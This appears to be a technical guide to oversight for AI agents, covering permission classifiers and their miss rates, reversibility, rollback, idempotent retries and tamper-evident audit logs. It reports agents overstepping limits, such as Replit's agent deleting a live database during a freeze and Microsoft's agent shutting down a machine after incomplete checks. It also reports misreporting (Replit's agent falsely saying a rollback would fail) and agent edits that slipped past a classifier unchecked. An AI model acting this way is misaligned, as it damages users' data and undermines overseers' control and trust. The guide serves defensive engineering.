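The fast filter alone would block about 850 harmless calls and 9 dangerous ones. Adding the slower check avoids about 810 of those mistaken blocks but lets through roughly one more dangerous call. That is a sensible trade for a coding agent, which can usually recover from a mistaken block by trying something else. For a rarely used tool that could do great damage, a developer might prefer to skip the slower check and send everything the filter flags to a person.

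In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly judged that the user had consented to it. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR", the classifier treated this as permission to force-push. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but every change did more harm than good. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

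With OpenAI's Auto-review, Codex acts freely inside a sandbox, and a separate agent reviews only the actions that would cross the sandbox's boundary. In an illustrative 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use, 720 would have crossed it, and without the reviewer a person would have been asked to approve each one. The reviewer approved 713 and refused 7. Codex found a safer route after 4 of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other 3.

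In OpenAI's tests, the reviewer blocked 90.3% of invented examples of overeager actions. Trębacz and colleagues warn that it offers no guarantee, because their own attacks sometimes misled it and it never examines what happens inside the sandbox. The arrangement works best if the sandbox contains nothing the agent could badly damage.

### Why an independent test found 81%

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 everyday software operations requests to cancel jobs, restart services, and delete stored files or code branches. The purpose of each request was clear, but its scope was often ambiguous. For example, a user might ask the agent to deal with "the stale jobs" in a range of ticket numbers when some nearby jobs belonged to a colleague. An answer key listed what the agent was allowed to change.

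The agent attempted 253 changes, and 142 of them affected something outside the answer key's limits. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142, a false-negative rate of 81%. It also blocked 22 of the 111 changes that stayed within the limits, or 19.8%.

Part of the difference from Anthropic's 17% arose because some changes never reached the classifier. The test environment kept its lists of jobs and stored files in the project folder. When the agent couldn't find the proper command for deleting a file, it often edited the list instead, and auto mode allows such edits without running the classifier. The agent made 51 of the 142 forbidden changes this way. The classifier checked the other 91 and allowed 64 of them, or 70.3%.

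The agent used whichever tool was at hand, and Ji and colleagues don't think it was trying to evade the check. A shop that carefully checks its refund tool could have the same gap if the agent can also edit the file the payment service takes its instructions from.

Most of the remaining difference probably comes from what each test counted as dangerous. Anthropic's 52 actions had all seemed wrong to a person. Ji and colleagues deliberately put permitted and forbidden items side by side, and their answer key included limits the user had never mentioned.

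Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, show how much those unstated limits matter. In November they ran the same 128 requests on newer versions of three coding agents. Claude Code's checker missed 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions (54%), Codex's missed 78 of 84 (93%) and Qwen Code's missed 28 of 35 (80%). These rates can't be used to rank the products, because each checker judged its own agent's actions. The rates also vary between runs. On the same 24 actions, Claude Code's checker missed 10 in one repeat and 16 in another.

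Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke only rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. A careful human with the same information would also have had to guess. So the 81% mainly measures how the checker performs when nobody has told it the limits. That is still common, since users rarely spell out every limit.

Yang and colleagues then stated the limits in each request, for example that the agent could delete only files in the development environment that belonged to Alex and to one component. They gave the checkers the same actions again.

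| Checker | Misses before | Misses after | False blocks before | False blocks after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, which rarely happens when a developer just makes a checker stricter. The agents also behaved better, and none attempted an out-of-scope action in 384 new runs with the limits stated.

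Switching to a stronger model helped far less. It did not help Codex or Qwen Code. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused to answer at the slower stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, the number it wrongly blocked rose from 23 to 134.

Yang and colleagues copied their statements from the answer key, so the statements were complete and correct, unlike those a hurried user would write. The shop has an advantage over most users because one written returns policy covers every customer. It can turn the policy into exact limits once and give them to both the agent and the checker.

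A checker with exact limits may still lack the facts to apply them. For example, a command to cancel a job contains only the job's ID, and the job's owner appears in an earlier result that Claude Code's checker never receives. A refund request has the same problem, because an order number doesn't show whose order it is. In a separate test with nine models, checkers given explicit limits missed 60% of out-of-scope cancellations without the earlier results and 4% with them.

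Giving the checker those results would bring back the risk that led Anthropic to remove them, since an attacker may have written some of the text. The harness can avoid this by looking up the facts itself. Claude Code already checks the state of the project before commands that could discard unsaved work, and passes what it finds to the classifier. The shop's harness could similarly supply the order's owner, price, delivery date and earlier refunds, without including anything the customer wrote.

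Codex's checker made another kind of mistake when it approved poorly authorised actions because the damage seemed small or reversible. It rates how well the user has authorised an action and how risky the action is, then combines the two ratings. In one run with the limits stated, it approved 16 of 30 actions that it had rated as poorly authorised but only moderately risky, usually for this reason. If an action breaks a stated rule, the checker should block it even if the damage looks small. Otherwise, a customer could collect many small refunds that the policy forbids.

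### Judging the operation, target and evidence

An action can be wrong even when the agent has permission to take it, as when Microsoft's agent shut down a virtual machine after completing only three of its five safety checks. Once the logging service failed and the agent couldn't complete the other two, it should have stopped and called a person.

Microsoft had an approval policy, but it didn't cover the route the agent used to reach the machine. The missing results should have counted against the shutdown.

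Microsoft concluded that the command alone isn't enough to decide whether an action needs approval. The decision depends on the combination of operation, target and evidence. Shutting down a disposable test machine after five successful checks is routine. The same command needs a person's approval if a critical service depends on the machine. It also needs approval if two of the five check results are missing, even on a less important machine.

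Microsoft is building a guard, separate from the agent's own reasoning, that scores each action on all three. Low-risk actions with current evidence will run, and the rest will wait for review. Microsoft calls this the least settled part of its design and has published no error rates for it. For now it uses a cruder rule that lets the agent read freely, requires approval for any change and forbids deletion. This rule is safe, but it treats restarting a test machine the same as restarting a critical one, and Microsoft acknowledges that a person who approves every meaningful action is still operating the system.

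Evidence is the hardest of the three to judge, because it often comes from the agent, which may have got it wrong or made it up. Ordinary code can do much of the checking. For example, the shutdown tool could refuse to run unless the harness itself had recorded five successful checks on that machine in the past ten minutes. When the logging service failed, two entries would have been blank, so the tool would have refused to run regardless of what the agent reported.

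The action's effect is another source of evidence. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tests several approval systems in a harness that rolls back any command they block. Rollback works well for changes to files, but the shop can't reverse a payment as easily.

### Approvals for the refund agent

Suppose the shop's 500 daily requests lead to 300 refunds, 30 of them above $50. A clerk who had to approve all 300 would pass 50 prompts before mid-morning. Anthropic's testers caught about one dangerous command in twenty after their first 50 prompts. If the harness handles the small refunds by rule, the clerk sees only the 30 large ones and a few odd cases, and has time to open the photographs.

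The harness should write the clerk's prompt from the order record. The prompt should give the item, the amount, the customer's earlier refunds and the reason the case needs a person. If the agent wrote the prompt, an instruction hidden in a customer's message could influence the description that the clerk relies on.

| Operation | Target and evidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Look up an order or add a note | The order belongs to this customer | Run |
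| Refund up to $50 | This customer's order, delivered in the past 30 days, not yet refunded | Run |
| Refund up to $50 | As above, but the customer has had two other refunds in 90 days | Ask a clerk |
| Refund up to $50 | The harness can't confirm the delivery date or earlier refunds | Ask a clerk |
| Refund over $50 | This customer's order, and the record supports the claim | Ask an employee whose own limit covers the amount |
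| Refund other buyers of a faulty batch | A list of orders, each checked by the harness | Ask a manager to approve the list |
| Send a reply | This customer, and nothing beyond the returns policy | Run |
| Send a reply | The message promises something outside the policy | Ask a clerk |
| Change a price or delivery address | Any order | Block |
| Refund another card or another customer's order | Any amount | Block |

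The harness applies the blocks first, and no clerk can override them from a prompt. A customer who really has moved house can go through the shop's usual identity check with staff. If nobody answers a request for approval, the refund stays pending.

Ordinary code can decide every row except the reply. The shop needs an action classifier there, because no simple rule can determine whether a sentence promises too much. The classifier's mistakes about replies would do less harm than mistakes about payments.

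Refunds for the faulty batch are better approved as a plan than one by one, because people seem to examine plans more closely than single actions. Microsoft warns that if a person approves only the plan, everything after it runs unchecked. The harness should therefore enforce the limits of what the manager approved, allowing one refund for each of the eleven listed orders and blocking any others.

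A customer can lie about a $40 kettle being cracked and still pass every test in the table. The shop could catch some of these lies by having a clerk approve every small refund, but it would pay for many hours of staff time to avoid a few false refunds, and the clerk would soon start approving requests without checking them.

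## Making actions reversible

Some wrongful refunds will pass every check. The shop can lose less money on these if it is able to undo them, and the developer has to make that possible beforehand.

### What counts as undoing

Exact restoration puts everything back as it was. If the agent adds a note to the wrong order, for example, a clerk can delete it. Compensation is a further action that makes up for the first. If the agent refunds the wrong order and the shop charges the customer again, the shop gets the money back, but the customer has two extra lines on their card statement and may be annoyed. Some effects allow neither. Once the agent has emailed one customer's address to another customer, the shop can't make the recipient forget it.

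Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, give three conditions for exact restoration:

- Someone recorded the earlier state in full.
- Whoever is undoing the action can already write that state back without another person's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

The misplaced note meets all three conditions if only staff can read it. If customers can read the notes on their orders, the note fails the third condition once the customer opens the page.

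Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes and suggest how freely an agent should take each. The last column gives examples from the shop.

| Class | Meaning | Suggested policy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Act | Look up an order |
| R1, restorable | The action meets all three conditions | Act, then notify | Change a return status after saving the old one |
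| R2, compensable | A known further action gives an acceptable result at a limited cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance | Book a courier who charges $5 to cancel |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | Pay a refund that only the customer can send back |
| R4, irreversible | Disclosure, or a loss that nothing can reverse or make good | Never act without explicit authorisation | Email a customer's address to a stranger |

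The same tool can belong to different classes at different times. The shop can freely cancel a refund while the payment service holds it overnight, but after the service pays, the refund is in R3. Waghmare and Sufi found that recovery also depended on circumstances when they closed browser tabs containing unsaved text. Reopening the tab restored text in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and none of the three restored text in a richer editor.

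Reversibility is also different from severity. Any message deliberately sent to an outsider is in R4, so even "your refund is on its way" counts as irreversible. If the shop applied the suggested policy to each message separately, a clerk would have to approve every reply, but the shop can authorise in advance any reply that stays within the returns policy. Waghmare and Sufi warn against using their classes in place of judging severity, since an action the shop can compensate for may still do serious harm first.

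Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, use a similar scheme with four classes. They point out that once the agent has acted, a better planner can't avoid the work of compensating for the action. A developer can reduce that work only by changing the tools or postponing the steps that are hard to undo.

### Rating 536 tools

Waghmare and Sufi applied their classes to 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. Their draft registry puts 333 of the tools (62%) in R0, the class for tools that change nothing. Of the other 203, 115 are in R4 and only 31 are in R1.

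These ratings are judgements, drafted with help from AI, and the classes are harder to apply than they look. Sufi reviewed 150 of the tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed, and settled on a class for 148. Only 75 of his ratings (50.7%) matched the draft. This figure measures agreement between two AI-assisted opinions, either of which could be wrong, so it doesn't measure accuracy.

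In 67 of the 73 mismatches, the review put the tool in a less reversible class than the draft had. The sample included all 31 tools that the draft had classed as restorable, but the review put only two tools in that class. Some of the differences depended on whether an outsider might have seen the change and on who would carry out the recovery. Developers should be suspicious of any untested claim of exact restoration.

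Waghmare and Sufi also examined whether the classes would help a harness decide when to ask for approval. They worked out where different rules would have paused the agent in 2,158 recorded runs from two benchmarks. One simple rule paused it before any change. Their "session guard" used the classes. Once the agent had read any data, the guard also treated every call that could send data out as R4, unless the destination was on an approved list.

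In 29 runs, the researchers could link a successful attack to a particular action. The guard would have paused the agent before all 29 actions, and the simple rule before 18 of them. Over 1,209 runs without an attack, the guard would have asked for approval 1,904 times and the simple rule 1,895 times.

All 11 extra catches came from treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak. When Waghmare and Sufi treated such visits as ordinary reading, the extra catches disappeared and the guard caught 18 attacks. The improvement therefore seems to come from the rule about sending data, and the replay provides no evidence that the reversibility classes catch more attacks.

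Both rules would also have interrupted most ordinary work. Under the guard, only 119 of the 770 successful attack-free runs would have finished without a prompt. All the runs used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. Nobody ran the agents again, so the replay can't show what they would have done after a pause or whether a person would have refused the action.

### Snapshots and the Replit deletion

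A snapshot is a saved copy of a system at one moment. In July 2025, a snapshot probably let Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, recover a database deleted by an app-building agent he was testing from the coding platform Replit. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, during a freeze that was supposed to prevent any changes to live systems. According to SaaStr, Replit had no planning-only mode at the time, so the freeze seems to have been only an instruction to the agent.

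The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback would not work. Fortune says he recovered the data manually, but in a post quoted by LatestLY he wrote that "the rollback did work". The Stack quoted Replit documentation describing a rollback that covered database changes, but SaaStr says the agent had no access to the company's documentation on backups.

Many of the details come from Lemkin's posts, including the agent's statement that it had panicked. That statement is weak evidence of the cause because a model can produce a plausible explanation for almost anything. But Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data and called the deletion unacceptable. Replit then began separating development databases from those that serve live apps. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can't modify a live database.

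Lemkin told Fortune that, in hindsight, he would have challenged the agent's answer instead of relying on it. The shop's staff should know how to restore the order database themselves and practise doing it.

A system can reconstruct a snapshot from a record of changes instead of storing a full copy. Neon, which supplies Replit's databases, keeps a history of every change, so it can open a database as it stood at an exact time. By default, Replit keeps seven days of this history for live databases, which is not enough to undo a mistake that nobody notices for eight days.

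Restoring a snapshot can also destroy good work. Suppose the shop's agent scrambles the return status of 40 orders at 10 a.m. and a clerk notices at 2 p.m. If the shop restores the whole database to 9:59, it fixes the 40 orders but loses every order that customers placed in the next four hours. The payment service still has those customers' money, but the shop has no record of what they bought. Replit warns that after such a restore, a user can go back to earlier points but can't return to later ones.

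Waghmare and Sufi tested this problem on text files. An agent edited a file, a second writer sometimes edited it afterwards, and the researchers then tried three ways of removing the agent's edit. A three-way merge compares the saved original, the agent's version and the current file to identify the agent's changes. They tried each combination on four files and got the same result every time.

| Later edit by a colleague | Restore the whole snapshot | Restore only if nothing has changed since | Three-way merge |
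|---|---|---|---|
| None | Removes the agent's edit | Removes the agent's edit | Removes the agent's edit |
| In another paragraph | Erases the colleague's work | Leaves the file for a person | Removes only the agent's edit |
| On the same line | Erases the colleague's work | Leaves the file for a person | Leaves the file for a person |

They found the same danger in databases and in Git. In one database test, the agent created a table and a colleague added a row to it. Deleting the table made the database look exactly as it had before, but the colleague's row was gone. In Git, a standard undo command removed a colleague's later change from the branch and left the agent's change in place. A recovery test therefore has to check both that the mistake is gone and that later work survives.

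To fix its 40 scrambled orders, the shop should open the 9:59 version without restoring it, copy the old return statuses from it, and correct only those orders. Replit's read-only view of past data would suit this. If a clerk has since changed one of the orders, the clerk should decide its current status.

### Drafts, delays and staged effects

The harness can delay an agent's emails, since restoring a snapshot can't recall them once they are sent. The agent writes a draft, and the harness sends it ten minutes later unless someone cancels. Until then, deleting the draft restores the earlier state exactly because no outsider has seen it.

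The shop can delay refunds in the same way. If a fault causes wrongful refunds for eight hours before anyone notices, a 12-hour hold lets a clerk cancel all of them. If no person or program checks the refunds during the hold, the delay only makes honest customers wait.

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, extend the idea from single messages to whole tasks. Their system sits between the agent and its tools and works as follows:

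1. Cordon makes changes to files in a private copy. The agent can read its own changes there, but nobody else can see them.
2. Messages, payments and other outside actions wait in an outbox.
3. When the work is ready, Cordon checks all the changes and waiting actions together, along with a record of which information each one came from.
4. If everything passes, Cordon applies the file changes and releases the outbox. If not, it discards both.

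Checking an agent's steps together can reveal problems that no single step shows. For example, an agent investigating an outage reads a log that contains a secret key, summarises the log and prepares a message to the team. Each step is normal, but the message may contain the key. The shop's agent could make a similar mistake if it opened two orders to sort out a mix-up and then copied one customer's address into its reply to the other.

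Chen and colleagues ran 45 workflows in which an agent would do something harmful. Without protection, the harm occurred in all 45. Stand-ins for existing defences, such as sandboxes and output filters, stopped 14, detected 5 only afterwards and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45. The test favours Cordon, because they built the workflows around the kinds of risk it checks for and adapted the competing defences themselves.

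In 15 trials with failed tasks, Cordon rolled back the agent's changes in a median of 4 milliseconds, and the task could continue correctly every time. Git's restore command ignores untracked files, so it left a median of 73 differences in the files, and none of the 15 tasks could continue. A more thorough Git clean-up allowed 12 of them to continue.

With Cordon, the average task took 31 seconds instead of 26 when the researchers approved every flagged action. On samples from two standard benchmarks, the agent completed about as many ordinary tasks with Cordon as without it.

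Cordon can't recall an action after releasing it, and it doesn't protect against tools that bypass it. Staging is also awkward when the agent needs a real result to continue. If a reply to a customer has to include a courier's tracking number, the harness must book the courier before the agent can finish the reply. The shop would then have to release the work in parts and be ready to compensate for the earlier parts if a later one fails.

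### Compensating in reverse order

Database researchers described this approach in 1987 under the name "saga". A saga divides a long job into steps and pairs each step with an action that compensates for it. If the job fails partway, the system runs the compensating actions for the completed steps, starting with the most recent.

Suppose the shop lets its agent send replacement kettles. The agent reserves a kettle, creates a replacement order that uses it, and books a courier. A clerk then discovers that the customer's claim was false. The harness cancels the courier for $5, cancels the order, and releases the kettle. If it released the kettle first, another customer could buy it while the replacement order still depended on it.

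*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes two agent systems that work this way. SagaLLM prepares compensating actions when it plans a job and runs them in reverse order if the job fails. STRATUS, which repairs cloud services, keeps a stack of the actions it has taken and has a separate agent for undoing them.

*Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) stresses that a compensating action is a separate operation, with its own permissions and ways to fail. For example, cancelling a delivery may fail because the courier has already collected the parcel. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) adds that compensation gets harder when several agents work on the same records, because undoing one agent's work may require changes to another's.

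The *Five-Plane* paper proposes that permission to take an action should include permission to compensate for it. This makes sense for the courier, since an agent that can book collections but can't cancel them can't undo a mistaken booking. It would be a bad rule for refunds, because compensating for a refund means charging the customer's card, and an agent that can charge cards can do more damage than one that can only issue small refunds. The shop should leave those charges to staff.

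### Searching for an inverse before acting

Before allowing an agent to make a change, POLAR searches for a sequence of tools that would undo it. If it can't find a good enough sequence, it blocks the change.

A person first writes down how each tool's effects could be undone. For a proposed change, POLAR consults this list and the current state of the database, then gives each undo step a score between 0 and 1. An exact inverse scores the author's confidence in that entry. For a compensating step, POLAR reduces the score by the share of value lost, so 95% confidence and a 10% loss give 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. An irreversible effect scores 0. The whole sequence gets the score of its weakest step:

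*reversibility of the change = lowest score of any step in the undo sequence*

POLAR blocks the change if this score is below 0.80, so one irreversible effect is enough to block it, even if the rest would be easy to undo.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. POLAR raised the average task score in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and company. The score rose by 0.11 to 0.18 points for four of the six models on airline tasks, but fell for five of the six on retail tasks. GPT-OSS-120B's retail score fell from 0.455 to 0.213.

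POLAR's most frequent blocks in the retail tests included returns and exchanges of delivered goods, because these have effects outside the retailer's system. Customers often have good reason to ask for them, and Kang and colleagues think the blocks may explain the lower scores. The shop's refund agent would be useless if it refused every payment it couldn't take back. A $50 cap and an approval rule for unusual cases suit the job better, because they limit the loss from a refund without requiring the refund to be reversible.

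Even the airline gains may have little to do with the search. When Kang and colleagues removed so many entries from the list that POLAR blocked nearly every change, the score rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full list. Blocking most changes may help a weak agent that often makes wrong ones. POLAR also never carries out the undo sequences it finds, so nobody knows how many would work. The list could still help a developer find tools whose actions can't be undone.

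### When the confirmation gets lost

An agent can also do damage by repeating a correct action. Suppose a customer bought a $40 kettle as part of a $120 order, and the kettle arrived cracked:

1. The agent requests a $40 refund, and the harness sends the request to the payment service.
2. The payment service pays the customer $40.
3. The connection fails before the confirmation reaches the harness.
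4. The harness reports an error, and the agent requests the refund again.
5. The payment service receives another valid request and pays another $40.

The shop's rule of one refund per item doesn't help if the harness records a refund only when the confirmation arrives. The payment service may refuse to refund more than the customer paid, but that limit wouldn't block $80 in refunds on a $120 payment.

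The error in step 4 is misleading because it doesn't show whether the payment happened. The same error would appear if the request had never reached the payment service, in which case trying again would be right.

An idempotency key is a label on a request that lets the receiving service recognise a repeat and not perform it twice. Before first requesting a refund, for example, the harness creates and saves a key, which it then sends with the request. The payment service stores the key with the result. If the harness tries again with the same key, the service returns the stored confirmation without paying again.

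The receiving service has to support this. If the service ignores the key, the harness has only its own log of sending a request and getting no answer. *Evidence-Guided Recovery* explains that such a log can't replace a record at the receiving end. The service also has to save the key and make the payment as a single operation. If it paid and then crashed before saving the key, the next attempt would pay again.

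The harness also has to give a retry the same key as the original request, so the model shouldn't invent a new key each time. But two separate refunds need different keys. If a customer bought two $40 kettles and both arrived cracked, a key made only from the order number and the amount would block the second refund. Adding a different number to the key for each item prevents this.

### How often agents recover

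In *UndoBench*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) measured how agents cope with lost confirmations. They ran 12 workflows, such as renewing a subscription or sending a wire transfer, in pairs, with one normal run and one in which a confirmation was lost after the action had succeeded. The main study contains 2,880 pairs across two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, and three ways of handling errors.

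The agents succeeded in 83.5% of normal runs. Where the normal run had succeeded, they recovered from a lost confirmation only 46.7% of the time. Naive retry, which repeats a failed call up to three times, produced a duplicate effect in 53.3% of trials.

Idempotency keys helped only where the receiving service supported them, which was the case in 3 of the 12 workflows. Those three had no duplicates. Three others avoided duplicates for other reasons, such as a database that refused to make the same change twice. In five of the remaining six, every trial produced a duplicate even though the agent had sent a key.

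Sah and colleagues then repeated the test with two commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, which succeeded in 79.2% of normal runs. With naive retry, they recovered in 21.5% of the cases where the normal run had succeeded, and 58.4% of trials produced duplicates. The newer models did no better than the small ones, perhaps because naive retry repeats the call without checking what happened.

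Changing the services made far more difference. When Sah and colleagues added support for keys to all 12, the commercial models recovered in 97.2% of cases and produced no duplicates. Most of the remaining failures occurred when a model returned an empty or invalid response before calling any tool.

If a service doesn't support keys, the harness can check the outcome of the first attempt before trying again. The shop's harness could request a list of the order's refunds from the payment service. Sah and colleagues tested this on four workflows with the commercial models, and also varied when the failure occurred.

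| Response to the error | Recovery if nothing had changed yet | Recovery if the change was half done | Recovery if only the confirmation was lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive retry | 77% | 0% | 43% |
| Idempotency keys, where supported | 77% | 0% | 46% |
| Check, then retry | 77% | 26% | 75% |

All three methods did equally well when nothing had happened yet, because trying again is then safe. A half-finished change is the hardest case. Checking worked on one of the four workflows, where the agent saw that a new cloud service was already running and moved on to the next step. In another, an interrupted Git operation left a lock file that blocked further changes, and checking couldn't remove it.

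UndoBench has only 12 test workflows, all in simulated systems, and it deliberately breaks the connection far more often than it would fail in ordinary use. Its percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often a real shop would pay twice. Double payments would happen the same way in a real payment system, though, and the shop can easily test for them by dropping a confirmation in its payment provider's test system. If the provider supports neither keys nor a reliable list of refunds, the harness should pass the case to a clerk instead of trying again.

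A restart can produce many duplicates at once. Suppose the harness crashes at 3 p.m. and restores the agent to a checkpoint from 2 p.m. The agent's context no longer includes the refunds it issued in that hour, although the customers have already received them. If the agent processes the same messages again, it may issue all of those refunds a second time. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, names duplicate effects after a restart as a typical failure. Only 27 of the 435 works it covers offer any way to roll back.

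The shop should therefore keep its idempotency keys and its list of refunds where restoring a checkpoint can't overwrite them. *Always-On Agents* also recommends linking each outside action to the records that justified it. If the shop later learns that a supplier's list of faulty kettles was wrong, it can then find the refunds based on it and leave the others in place.

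## Recording what the agent did

If the agent pays the wrong refund, the shop has to find out why and may need to find other refunds with the same fault. For this it needs a trace, the ordered record of one agent run, with its inputs, tool calls, results and approvals. The conversation with the customer isn't enough, because the agent's reply may not match what it did to the order.

### What each record has to answer

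Microsoft tests whether its own platform can show, for every consequential action, who requested the action, which operation the agent carried out, what that operation affected, which data it sent, what evidence justified the action, and on whose authority the agent acted. The person who requests an action is often not the source of the authority for it. For example, a customer can ask for a refund, but the authority to pay it comes from the shop's returns policy or from a manager.

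Suppose a customer buys a $12 mug and a $40 kettle in one order, then writes that something arrived cracked and attaches a photograph. The agent refunds the kettle. The record of that refund might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | Requested December 3, 14:02:07; confirmed 14:02:09 |
| Who asked | Customer C-2208, logged in, conversation V-5519 |
| What the agent did | Refunded $40.00; payment number P-7730 |
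| What it touched | Order 61873, item 2 (kettle), original card |
| Data it sent | Amount, payment reference and idempotency key, to the payment service |
| Evidence | Order record: delivered November 27, no earlier refunds. Photo report: crack visible |
| Authority | Returns policy version 14, rule 3: damaged item up to $50, no approval needed |
| Software | Versions of the model, its instructions and the harness |
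| Place in the trace | Trace T-9034, step 8, parent step 1 |

The harness should record the agent's actions from its own data, because a model's account of what it did can be wrong. Replit's agent, for example, wrongly told its user that a rollback would not work. The trace can include the model's explanations, but they only show what the model wrote.

The shop can use the software versions to find other refunds that the same fault may have affected. A record-keeping guide from AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, lists the model's version and settings among the usual contents of a record, along with inputs, outputs and alerts.

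The table combines two log entries. The harness writes one before it sends the request and another when the confirmation arrives. If it crashes in between, staff will see that the second entry is missing and know to check with the payment service before anyone tries again. If the harness can't write the first entry, it should hold the refund and pass the case to a clerk.

### Joining the records of one run

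One refund involves several model calls and tool calls, and perhaps a second agent. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for monitoring software, has conventions for recording these operations. Each operation becomes a span, a record with a start time, an end time and other details. All spans in a run share a trace ID, and each also has its own span ID and the ID of its parent, the operation that started it. Software can use these IDs to rebuild the run as a tree, even if the spans come from different machines.

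The conventions also standardise names. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends naming a model call after the operation and the model. Tool calls use the label `execute_tool` followed by the tool's name, and a call to an agent uses `invoke_agent`. The kettle refund would produce nine spans:

| Span | Parent | Operation | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | `invoke_agent` (refund agent) | The whole run |
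| 2 | 1 | `chat` | The model read the message and requested the order |
| 3 | 1 | `execute_tool` (order look-up) | The harness returned an order with two items |
| 4 | 1 | `chat` | The model requested a check of the photograph |
| 5 | 1 | `invoke_agent` (photo checker) | The second agent's run |
| 6 | 5 | `chat` | The photo checker reported a crack |
| 7 | 1 | `chat` | The model requested the refund |
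| 8 | 1 | `execute_tool` (refund) | The payment service paid $40 |
| 9 | 1 | `chat` | The model wrote the reply |

When the refund agent calls the photo checker, the harness has to send the trace ID and the parent's span ID with the request. Otherwise the photo checker's work appears as a separate run, and an investigator can't tell which refund it belonged to. If another company runs the photo checker and doesn't return its spans, the shop's trace stops at span 5.

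Monitoring systems often keep only a sample of traces to save money. A sample is enough to measure how fast the agent responds, but the shop must keep the record of every refund because a sample might omit the one it needs.

### Finding the cause of a wrong payment

Two days later, the customer writes that her kettle works perfectly and it was the mug that cracked. An investigator could work backwards from the payment:

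1. She searches for payment number P-7730 and finds one request and one confirmation. The payment service also lists only one refund for the order, so this isn't a double payment after a lost confirmation.
2. The authority field cites a rule that allows refunds of up to $50 for damaged items. The harness applied its limits correctly, but to the wrong item.
3. The delivery date and refund history are correct, which leaves the photo report.
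4. In span 6, she finds that the refund agent had asked whether "the kettle in this photo" was cracked. The photo checker answered that a crack was visible, but the photograph shows a mug.
5. The customer's original message said only that "it" was cracked. The order look-up returned two items, and in span 4 the model assumed that "it" meant the kettle.

Neither the message nor the photograph contains planted instructions, so this looks like an accidental error. The model guessed which item the customer meant, and its leading question kept the photo checker from catching the error. The shop could require the photo checker to name the damaged item without a hint, and the harness to compare that name with the refund request. The shop could then search for other refunds that used the same version of the photo check on orders with more than one item.

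The investigator needed the text of the messages for the last two steps. With only the names and times of the calls, she would have known that a photo check took place but not what the refund agent asked.

### How settled the conventions are

OpenTelemetry still labels its conventions for generative AI as "Development", so names and fields may change. Greptime (2026) lists changes in five successive versions. One replaced the field that names the model's provider, another added conventions for the Model Context Protocol, and a later one required each tool span's name to include the tool's name. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved the conventions into a separate repository in June 2026, and that the repository had no official release as of August 21.

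The OpenTelemetry conventions for generative AI were still in development in October, when Fngi (2026) warned in *Day 29｜展望：OpenTelemetry GenAI 語意慣例的下一步與生態系演進* that different software kits may use different names for the same thing. If an update changes a name, a dashboard that filters on the old one can lose data without reporting an error. Fngi recommends converting names to one standard form before storing the records and regularly checking that the dashboard still covers all the data. To do this, the shop could compare the number of refund spans each day with the number of refunds the payment service paid. Fngi also notes that the conventions describe single model calls fairly well but are less developed for agents that work together.

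Numbers recorded under the same name may not be comparable. Holloran (2026), in *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry*, warns that token counts don't always measure the same thing and need converting before anyone compares costs. If one provider includes recently processed text in its input count and another leaves it out, adding the two counts gives a meaningless total. A harness that stops a run at $2 could then stop it too early or too late.

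The conventions are still worth using because the shop would otherwise have to maintain a private format itself, and support for them is growing. Smith (2026), in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack*, reported that Anthropic began a public beta in October that lets developers send traces from its Claude Platform to their existing monitoring tools. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents write much of the code that connects other software to the conventions. A separate program checks the resulting records against the conventions, and engineers review the code.

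The shop will still need fields of its own for the returns policy, the evidence and the source of authority.

### Protecting the log

An agent that can edit its own log can remove the evidence of a mistake, perhaps while tidying up files. The harness should therefore send each entry to storage that the agent can't reach. An append-only log accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone change or delete old ones. The staff who run the agent shouldn't be able to override this, since they may want to hide their own mistakes. AESIA suggests making someone who doesn't develop or administer the system responsible for capturing records.

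A hash-linked log makes tampering detectable. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and even a small change to the text produces a different one. Each entry's fingerprint also covers the fingerprint before it:

*fingerprint of entry n = hash(contents of entry n, fingerprint of entry n − 1)*

If someone changes a $400 refund in entry 500 to $40, the fingerprint stored with that entry no longer matches its contents. If they replace that fingerprint too, entry 501 no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log. Bernstein's *EU AI Act Article 12 evidence pack*, the documentation for one tool, describes a linked log that an auditor can check offline.

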